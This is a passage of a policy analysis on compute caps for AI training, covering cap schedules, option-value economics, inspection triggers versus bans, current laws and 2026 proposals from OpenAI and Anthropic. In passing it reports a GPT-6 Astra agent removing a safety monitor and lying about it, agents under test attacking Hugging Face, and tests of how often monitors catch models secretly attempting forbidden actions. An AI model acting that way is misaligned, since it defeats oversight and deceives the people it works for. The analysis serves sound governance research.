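If the sixfold estimate is right, the falling cap is clearly better, because it keeps new models at or below the anchor's ability throughout and permits much larger runs in the early years. If the estimate is wrong, the falling cap fails within the first year. In the running example, a run that matches 3.3 times the anchor has more than a one-in-eight chance of crossing the danger onset. The fixed cap stays safe for three years, which gives the regulator time to discover the mistake.

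A regulator can get much of both benefits by starting the falling cap with a spare year of margin, at 1.4 × 10^25 in this example. If the true rate is 20, new models would still be below the anchor after one year, and the regulator could make the cap fall faster before the second. The regulator would have to measure each year how much compute the best current methods need to match the anchor, and companies would have to reveal methods they now keep secret.

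The schedule would also face political resistance. Each cut would forbid previously legal runs, so developers would hurry to finish large runs before it took effect and lobby for a delay. Cuts that happen automatically unless members vote to stop them would be harder to delay than cuts that each need a new agreement. Enforcement would get harder with each cut, although a fixed low cap would be hard to enforce from the start.

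### What could leave the margin too small

*The Closing Window* describes several ways a training limit could lose its force. Algorithms could improve, or a new approach to AI could need far less training compute than today's methods. Heavy use of run-time compute could make a model dangerous even though its training stayed under the limit. Developers might also learn to spread one large run over many small clusters that nobody monitors. The limit would then still be at the right level, but inspectors could not enforce it. The paper rates the spread of better algorithms and new approaches as almost impossible to reverse, and distributed training and failed research limits as difficult to reverse.

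Several of these would call for measures other than a larger margin. The paper suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or monitoring how people run models as well as how they train them. A margin works best against gradual improvement, which a regulator can measure and plan for. No plausible margin would cover a new approach that cut the compute needed by a factor of a million.

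Gradual improvement would also eventually make any cap useless. One H100 running for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 operations. If the compute needed to match the anchor's ability fell sixfold every year, a developer could match it with a year-long run on that chip after 5.4 years, or after 8.8 years if it fell threefold. These estimates ignore the chip's limited memory, and they may be too short if improvements reduce compute less in small runs. *The Closing Window* warns that nobody knows how to recognise such points of no return in advance and advises governments to act before the evidence is clear.

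## Starting low or high when some mistakes cannot be undone

Governments can revise a cap after a treaty takes effect, so they must choose whether to start low and raise it as evidence of safety comes in, or start high and lower it when signs of danger appear. The choice matters mostly because governments cannot correct some mistakes. The main argument for starting low is that nobody can undo a catastrophe, but a low start also has effects that are hard to undo.

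### The value of waiting to learn

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land development that cannot be reversed. Leaving the land alone keeps open the choice to develop it later. If people also expect to learn more about the consequences, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call quasi-option value. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) makes a similar argument about a motorway through the forests around Paris.

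Suppose a regulator caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and could raise the cap to 10^26. There is a 3% chance that runs between the two levels are dangerous, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and the extra scale is worth 2 units in each of two periods. These figures are invented. Companies have already trained models in this range, but in the running example about a 3% chance of danger remains if a dangerous model had a 30% chance of going unnoticed.

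| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap now | 97% × (2 + 2) − 3% × 100 | 0.88 |
| Never raise it | – | 0 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, raise it only if safe | 97% × 2 | 1.94 |

Waiting is the best choice because the regulator gives up only one period of benefits but avoids the whole risk. If the regulator waited and learned nothing, raising the cap for the second period alone would be worth 1.94 − 3, or −1.06, so the cap would stay low and waiting would be worth 0. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 1.94, and this increase is the quasi-option value.

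Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing quasi-option value with the overall advantage of waiting, which here is 1.94 − 0.88, or 1.06. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the overall advantage can be. If the loss from a catastrophe were only 50, raising the cap now would be worth 2.38 and waiting would still be worth 1.94, so the regulator should raise it at once.

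The answer also has to come within about one and a half periods for waiting to be better than raising the cap now, because each period of delay lowers expected value by 1.94 and knowing the answer avoids an expected loss of 3. If the loss from a catastrophe is more than about 130, raising the cap now is worse than never raising it, so the regulator should start low even if it would learn nothing by waiting. Learning would then matter only for deciding whether the cap could ever rise.

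Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, points out that the option value is zero if no new information will arrive or if the decision can be reversed. The waiting also has to happen at the safer level. Treich's example is the ozone layer. Governments knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone but did not sign a treaty until 1987, and emissions continued meanwhile.

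### When expected learning argues for less caution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that regulators who expect to know more later should be more careful now only under a fairly restrictive condition. In their model, people consume a useful product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage is proportional to the total amount they consume over two periods. Before the second period, scientists learn something about how toxic it is.

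Better science has two opposite effects on how much people should consume in the first period. It lets them adjust more efficiently later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their later exposure to the risk vary more, depending on what the scientists find, and cautious people prepare for that by consuming less now. The second effect is larger when

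P > 2A

where A is absolute risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike a gamble, and P is absolute prudence, a measure of how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. For the utility function economists use most often, with relative risk aversion γ and consumption x, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x. The condition then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ has to be below 1.

In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, Gollier and colleagues compare a useless forecast with one that shifts the odds from 50:50 to 70:30. The better forecast cuts the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people cannot undo past consumption. Without that constraint, the better forecast makes no difference when γ is 1 and raises the best first-period consumption when γ is 2. Jones's estimates of acceptable extinction risk mostly used values of 2 or 3, which do not meet the condition.

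The result gives only limited reason to reject a low cap. Damage in this model builds up with every unit consumed, whereas the danger in the two-period case comes from a single decision to allow larger runs. If that decision is all-or-nothing and irreversible, later information can raise the value of waiting but not of going ahead now. The condition matters more for harms that grow with use, such as the monthly risk from models already in service. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognise, although it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

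### What waiting can teach

The two-period case assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If there is only a chance q of that, waiting is worth 1.94 × q, which is more than 0.88 only if q is above about 45%. The tests also have to catch most dangers. A test that never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous models makes waiting worth

1.94 − 3 × (share of dangers missed)

To do better than raising the cap now, the test has to catch at least 65% of dangers.

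Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information available without developing a site and information that only development provides. Biologists can study the medicinal value of plants in a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Evidence about training runs is of both kinds.

Without larger training runs, researchers under a treaty like MIRI's could still test existing large models for dangerous abilities and study how they compute their answers internally, a field called interpretability. They could also train a series of small models with the same methods and measure how abilities change with scale.

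Dangerous-capability tests are still immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites AISI's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. It also describes Righetti's suggestion to start with results that would convince policymakers and work backwards to a practical test, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. This trial could use existing models, so it could go ahead under a low cap.

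Studying existing models would not show what a new run of 10^26 FLOP could do with better algorithms, and it would reveal little about runs larger than any completed so far. Bostrom argues for pausing late, and some people who favour a controlled build-up add that very capable models could help with safety research. Sceptics reply that a model able to do the hard parts of that research would already be too dangerous to trust.

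When only development provides the information, Fisher and Hanemann ask how much development is needed. If one exploratory well provides enough information, nobody needs to build the whole oil field. Scholefield and colleagues report two proposals that would work like an exploratory well. Miotti and Wasil would let only one international body train models above 10^24 FLOP, and Bilge proposes a joint laboratory for runs above 10^23 FLOP, with a total ban above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

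In the two-period case, a single laboratory could train a 10^26 model in the first period and keep it isolated, and everyone could train at that size in the second period if the laboratory found no danger. If isolation held for 90% of dangerous models, the expected loss would fall from 3 to 0.3, and the plan would be worth 1.64, compared with 0.88 for raising the cap immediately. Isolation would have to work at least 65% of the time for the plan to be better, and the Hugging Face attack is a reason not to assume that it would.

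### Each increase as an experiment

Raising a cap in small steps is not by itself safer than raising it all at once. If danger begins somewhere between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and gives no warning, four small steps together carry the same 3% chance of crossing that point as one large step to the same level. Small steps help only if a model just below that point shows warning signs, and if regulators notice them and stop.

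To see how much warnings could help, we can use two invented assumptions. The first is that the onset of danger is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. The second is that a model within half an order of magnitude below the onset has an 80% chance of giving a warning that regulators recognise.

| Increase from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | Chance of a warning before the onset | Chance of crossing the onset |
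|---|---|---|
| one step of two orders of magnitude | 20% | 2.4% |
| two steps of one order | 40% | 1.8% |
| four steps of half an order | 80% | 0.6% |

Steps should therefore be no larger than the range over which warnings appear. Nobody knows how wide that range is, and the jumps in AISI's network tests suggest it could be narrow for some abilities. Steps smaller than half an order of magnitude would reduce the risk further only if each extra model gave a new chance of a warning.

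*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026), an economics paper on unknown tipping points, treats each untried level as an experiment that may trigger a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. Earlier steps may therefore have set off a catastrophe that has not yet arrived, and the best policy depends on how likely that is. Experimentation can stop and resume later. An earlier version, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Salanié and Liski, 2019), describes rapid experiments followed by more cautious periods of waiting to see what happens.

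For a cap, the delay determines how long to wait between increases. If a danger has a 10% chance of becoming visible each month, as in the earlier made-up example, a regulator who raised the cap every three months would have only a 27% chance of seeing a danger from one increase before deciding on the next. With yearly increases, the chance would be 72%.

The best pace also depends on whether people can repair the damage. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a manager who chooses pollution levels one after another to learn where damage begins, and who can reverse the damage at a cost. If repair is cheap, crossing the threshold is mostly a way of finding it. The same could be true of a training run that produced a model somewhat better at hacking than expected, if the developer still controlled the weights,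 but it is not true of a loss of human control.

Regulators may also need a rule that stops them from raising a cap too soon. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* analyses a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. If people know immediately when they have passed a tipping point, the fixed cap adds nothing, because they will stick to the best plan anyway. If they cannot tell, the plan that seemed best at the start may no longer seem best later, and they will be tempted to abandon it. A dangerous AI model may go unnoticed for months, so a minimum time between increases in the compute cap could guard against this temptation.

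### What a low start can cost for good

Under a low cap, companies may keep buying chips that they cannot use for large training runs. If total computing power doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years and about a thousandfold in five. At that rate, a company that could train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP when a treaty began could use about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in the same training time five years later.

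In the running example, if the treaty then ended and the company used all the extra chips, its run would have a more than 99% chance of crossing the danger onset, compared with 77% from better algorithms alone. Chips would accumulate under any fixed cap, but a lower cap leaves a larger gap between what companies are allowed to do and what they could do when the treaty ends.

The build-up of chips also makes the agreement harder to enforce while it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that both pause research on more capable AI while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. One country is six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after one year, it would take 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though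 the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

When there is less time to respond, inspectors have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, both countries find the agreement worth the cost as long as catching up would take at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, it would take less than that. The table shows how this date changes with the assumptions.

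| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verify that they do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | never |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | never |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any of these. But Gan chose the value that each country places on control, and the cost of inspections, without evidence. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the simulation, a country that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first after restarting.

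Gan's pause stops all research on capability, so the dates don't apply directly to a cap that allows smaller runs. The growing stock of chips is a problem for both the pause and the cap. A treaty that limited chip production could slow that growth, and the table suggests that this would greatly extend an agreement. Gan also suggests faster detection as the pause goes on, an earlier restart date or additional safeguards.

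A low cap may also use up political support. Voters and companies may put up with one long restriction but not two, so a government that sets a cap well below the level where danger begins may have no support left when danger is close. Starting high avoids this at first, but regulators would later have to forbid training runs that companies had built their businesses on, and lowering the cap would not recall models that developers had already published.

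Another risk of starting low is that nobody ever raises the cap. Officials are rarely blamed for a medicine that nobody invented, as they are for an accident they allowed. Strict rules can also last a long time. In 2025 the FDA used a 1958 American ban on cancer-causing food additives against Red No. 3. Gollier and colleagues cite a climate model by Kolstad in which strict early emission controls are no longer the best policy because people cannot relax them later.

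In the two-period case, a low start is better only if there is at least a 45% chance that research gives an answer and governments then act on it. If research succeeds 70% of the time and governments then raise the cap 65% of the time, waiting is worth about the same as raising it immediately. This dependence on governments acting is a good reason to write the conditions for an increase into the treaty at the start. Someone who puts the harm from a catastrophe above 130 should start low whatever that chance is, but would still lose most of the benefits of safe training if the cap never rose.

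### Who changes the cap, and on what evidence

Plans and laws differ on who should revise a threshold and how often. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have its members meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. The EU's AI Act gives the task to the EU AI Office, the revoked US executive order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce, and a vetoed California bill would have given it to a state agency.

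One way to combine these arrangements is to treat increases and reductions differently. In the two-period case, the loss is 2 from wrongly keeping the cap low for one period and 100 from wrongly raising it. A technical body should therefore be able to lower the cap quickly by itself, with checks every couple of months. Only the member governments should be able to raise it, at most once a year and after the technical body has published its evidence. MIRI's thirty-day emergency power to change thresholds would fit this scheme if it covered only reductions.

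The evidence that triggers each change should be in the treaty before anyone has a particular model to defend.

| Evidence | Change to the cap |
|---|---|
| A developer matches an older model's abilities with less compute | lower the cap by the same factor, less any planned increase |
| A model below the cap shows an ability that the treaty aims to prevent | lower the cap below the size of that model at once |
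| Inspectors find an undeclared large cluster or training run | no increase until they have accounted for it |
| Models at the present cap pass agreed tests and a full waiting period | governments may vote for one step up |

An agreed level of risk would make the last row less arbitrary. With the example's values, allowing runs up to 10^26 for one more period is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 2%. If the chance started at 3% and no model failed a test that catches 80% of dangers, it would fall to 0.6%. The technical body would have to publish the test's estimated miss rate as well as its result, and that estimate would be uncertain.

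The size of each step has to allow for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, governments that wanted effective compute to grow by half an order of magnitude a year would leave the FLOP limit unchanged. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, they would have to halve the limit every year, and raising it threefold would allow an 18-fold step in effective compute.

Members will often disagree, and the two largest could block each other indefinitely, so the default when they fail to agree may matter more than the voting rule. If the cap lapses by default, any member that wants larger runs can get them by refusing to vote. If the FLOP limit stays the same, the cap loosens as algorithms improve. Lowering the limit by default to match measured algorithmic progress would keep the cap on effective compute constant and give members that want larger runs a reason to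 negotiate.

That default favours members that would be happy for the cap never to rise. The treaty could reduce this problem by requiring members to vote within a fixed time whenever the evidence met its conditions for an increase. Any member that voted against would have to say which condition it thought the evidence had failed to meet. Members could still oppose an increase, but they would find it harder to keep a limit in place through delay alone.

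Each review would have to cover inspections too. In Gan's example, inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme can deter cheating at the start of the pause, because even a one-in-three chance of discovery in time makes cheating unattractive. By month 18, the average time to find a programme has to be below 19 months. If members kept the cap the same but did not strengthen inspections, cheating could become attractive.

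## Banning runs above the line or inspecting them

A government can use a FLOP level to ban larger training runs or to decide which runs officials will inspect. Most of the proposed treaties do both, and they set the screening trigger below the ban even when the same evidence supports both levels.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. A developer can calculate it in advance, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without revealing trade secrets. Training with less compute to stay under the line usually produces a weaker model, which also lowers the risk. Large runs are expensive, so most small companies stay below the line.

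Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a crude proxy for risk, so they would use it only to decide which models regulators get to see and which developers must put serious effort into understanding the risks. They would then use evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs.

Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone only when the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A ban on training fits this condition badly because it leaves no model to test, whereas a developer that has to guard a harmless model can show test results and ask the regulator to lift the precautions.

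Their advice to count only pre-training compute is now out of date. They gave it partly because later stages usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Reasoning models have since made post-training use much more compute, so a filter that counts only pre-training would miss part of the total. A recital of the EU's AI Act suggests also counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

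The main reply to Heim and Koessler is that examination comes too late if the run itself is dangerous. Evaluators need a model to test, and agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Reviewers who act before a run avoid that problem, but they have only the developer's plan, its security arrangements and results from smaller models. They have to forecast specific abilities, which are hard to predict from scaling laws.

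Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They argue that case-by-case regulation of models will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to inspection on its own, but a weaker one to inspection below a ban, where a mistaken approval lets through only a run that the treaty's drafters already considered fairly safe.

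### What crossing the line triggers in present laws

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and it bears the burden of proof if it argues that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

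The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

| Law | Level | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | notice to the Commission, model evaluations, work to reduce systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | duties began in August 2025; the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later |
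| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | a public report with each new model, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | above $500 million in revenue, a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

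The date in the last row comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before starting a run. The European Commission comes closest to a veto, since it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

A developer may also hand over documents that differ from the ones it uses. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

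Anthropic's proposed US federal law, released in June 2026 with its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also uses compute as a filter. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Regulators would review the criteria every year and eventually replace the FLOP figure with measures of capability.

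Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, objects that today's leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the level in sample legislation that Anthropic has circulated. The commentary gives no source for 10^27, and the companies don't publish the figure. If that figure is right, the hundredfold gap would be a serious flaw in a ban but may be reasonable for a threshold that only triggers inspection. The cost to smaller companies depends on whether a bill keeps the revenue and spending conditions.

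Using a compute threshold to select models for review also achieves little if the reviewers can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

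### Why the same evidence gives two levels

The rule for a ban was to raise the line until the hazard rate equals the loss ratio. A screening trigger follows the same rule with a much smaller ratio, because a false alarm leads only to a review and the world still gets the model. Suppose the loss from reviewing the runs in one more order of magnitude of compute is a hundredth of the loss from forbidding them (an invented figure, like the others in the running example). A loss ratio of 0.01 for the ban then becomes 0.0001 for the trigger.

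If the median onset of danger is 10^28 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the hazard rate reaches 0.0001 at about 10^22 FLOP and 0.01 at about 10^24.2. So a regulator that uses the same estimate of the danger and the same view of how bad a catastrophe would be for both decisions should start inspecting runs at less than a hundredth of the compute at which it starts banning them.

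These two figures make opposite assumptions about how well reviews work. Let s be the share of dangerous runs that a review stops before they do harm, r the cost of reviewing one order of magnitude of runs, v the value of permitting them and L the loss from a catastrophe. The levels are where

trigger: hazard rate = r / (s × L)

ban: hazard rate = v / ((1 − s) × L)

The trigger at 10^22 assumes that reviews stop every dangerous run, while the ban at 10^24.2 assumes that reviews stop none. The table uses the same s for both.

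| Dangerous runs that reviews stop | Screening trigger | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| none | no use | 10^24.2 |
| 10% | 10^23.0 | 10^24.2 |
| 50% | 10^22.3 | 10^24.6 |
| 90% | 10^22.1 | 10^25.8 |
| 99% | 10^22.0 | 10^29.5 |

Review quality hardly affects the trigger once reviews stop half the dangerous runs, but it can move the ban by five orders of magnitude. Someone who trusts reviews almost completely would set the ban at 10^29.5 FLOP, and has little need of one because no company can yet afford a run that large. For a ban as high as 10^27 to make sense in this example, reviews would have to stop about 96% of dangerous runs. AISI's view that tests can't yet certify a system as safe is a good reason not to assume reviews are that effective.

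The trigger depends more on what reviews cost. If reviewers wrongly refused one harmless run in twenty, the average cost of a review would be six times as high, and the trigger would rise from 10^22 to 10^22.8. There are also more small runs, so reviewing them costs more in total. If that cost were the same as before at 10^24 and tripled with each factor of ten below that, the trigger would be about 10^22.6.

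Evidence from past runs widens the gap between the ban and the inspection trigger. Suppose again that runs up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP seem safe, with a 4% chance that a dangerous model went unnoticed. At a loss ratio of 0.01, the ban should start at 5 × 10^26. If reviews stop every dangerous run, inspections should start at about 2 × 10^23, because a 4% chance is low enough to permit a run but too high to skip inspecting it. That chance would have to fall to about 0.04% before a regulator could stop inspecting runs up to the size of the ban.

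### Two tiers in practice

MIRI's treaty has this structure, with approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24. Both thresholds are close to those in the running example, but the example's figures are invented, so the match is not evidence for MIRI's levels. It does show that someone could consistently choose both thresholds if they thought a ban costs about a hundred times as much as a review and doubted that reviews catch much.

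Approval would also let inspectors enforce MIRI's rule that new runs use only older algorithms, so they would have to check a developer's methods as well as its FLOP count. Otherwise, companies could use the middle tier to develop more efficient methods, which would lower the amount of compute at which any developer's runs become dangerous.

If the trigger for review is low, approval can take longer than the run itself. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes 16 H100s only about a week, so a one-month approval process would last four times as long. Inspectors could reduce the delay by approving a laboratory's plan for a year's work instead of each run, then checking a sample of the runs. That would make reviews cheaper but probably less thorough.

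*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan have the same hundredfold gap at higher thresholds, with a licence or registration from 10^25 FLOP and a ban at 10^27. In the running example, a trigger at 10^25 is consistent with a ban at 10^27 only if a review is about an eighth as burdensome as a ban. If the median onset were 10^30 instead of 10^28, the ratio would have to be about a thirty-sixth. A review that takes a developer a few weeks is probably a smaller burden than either ratio implies, which suggests that these plans should start inspecting below 10^25, whatever the merits of their bans.

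As algorithms improve, the inspection trigger has to fall along with the ban. After two years of threefold annual progress, a trigger at 10^22 would have to fall to about 10^21, which 16 H100s reach in less than a day. Heim and Koessler describe pressure to raise the trigger. As computing gets cheaper, developers with fewer resources cross a fixed line, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive. Regulators may also learn that models of a certain size are harmless and stop inspecting them. MIRI's restrictions on research would ease this conflict by slowing the decline in the compute needed for a dangerous model. If the restrictions failed, regulators would have to either inspect a huge number of small runs or set the trigger too high to catch the dangerous ones.

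### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 two companies proposed rules that would stop development at a set capability level until developers met certain conditions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers could pass each successive threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". The thresholds would be defined using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

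Passing the first threshold would require monitorability, meaning that people can reliably see what a model is doing and why. OpenAI doesn't give a number for the threshold, set a pass mark for monitorability, or name anyone to do the checking. Pachocki's earlier version had the same gaps, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

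An outsider checking such a limit would have to verify the perplexity score and also test monitorability, with a test that works on a model that hides what it does. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. One possible test is to have models secretly attempt forbidden actions many times and count how many attempts the monitors catch. A developer would then need to show that the catch rate would hold for a model more capable than any it had tested, because the decision to go past a threshold comes before the next model is trained.

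The proposal is also voluntary. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and says that its pause in September had "a real competitive cost". A shared limit would remove that disadvantage only if each company could verify that the others were complying.

### Amodei's waiting period and power to stop training

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants to slow AI development but considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Three of the principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. The other two would restrict development directly.

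One proposal is a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, and would give human researchers time to study each new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

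The other is a power to stop training. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and could block the training or release of a model too capable for its developer's safeguards. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei prefers this to compute caps. The advantage is that an agency could let a developer with excellent security go ahead with a run that a fixed cap would forbid.

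A waiting period could slow AI development by limiting the help researchers get from AI. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If a new frontier model arrives every six months and a 90-day wait takes away all AI help for half of that time, progress would run at about half speed for half the time, slowing it by about a quarter overall. A 14-day wait would slow it by about 4%. The actual effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

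The wait would slow progress more if AI did more of the research. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same 90 days without it would slow progress by 45%. A waiting period would therefore slow today's progress only a little, but it would do more against a runaway process, which Amodei designed it to slow. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that progress could still accelerate dramatically from today's pace, Common Dreams reports.

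An inspector would have to know when training ended, whether the new model was significantly more capable than the previous one, and what staff used it for during the wait. Staff use would be the hardest to establish, because Amodei would probably exempt work on alignment, security and safety, and much of that work also makes models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that under Anthropic's 14-day rule the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. Outsiders also can't confirm that Anthropic delayed pre-training from November to January, since only its own documents record the original date.

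Evaluators inside the company could check usage logs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit them, but Mowshowitz thinks neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

An agency can test a finished model before release, but to block a training run it has to predict what the run would produce. For that it would need results from smaller models trained in the same way, and it would probably also need a FLOP threshold to decide whose plans to review. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams. Amodei's essay asks for a broader power. Under the bill's narrower standard, an agency would have to prove a danger that,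 Westover and Sheffield argue, nobody can reliably identify in advance.

| Rule | What somebody would have to check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above a FLOP level | the size of every large run | chip records and visits to computing centres |
| Screening trigger | the size of each run and the merits of its plan | the same, plus the plan and staff able to judge it |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | perplexity, other evaluations and how well monitors work | the model during training |
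| Amodei's waiting period | when training ended and how staff used the model afterwards | internal logs |
| Amodei's power to stop training | what a planned model could do and how secure its developer is | security systems, tests of smaller models and a forecast |

A ban needs the least access to a company's secrets, which matters most between rival countries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore expects that the United States would need an international deal. Chinese and American companies would be unlikely to let evaluators from the other country read their internal logs. Both governments might more easily accept inspectors who count chips and measure electricity use, and those inspectors could enforce a FLOP limit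 without seeing a model's weights or the details of its training methods.
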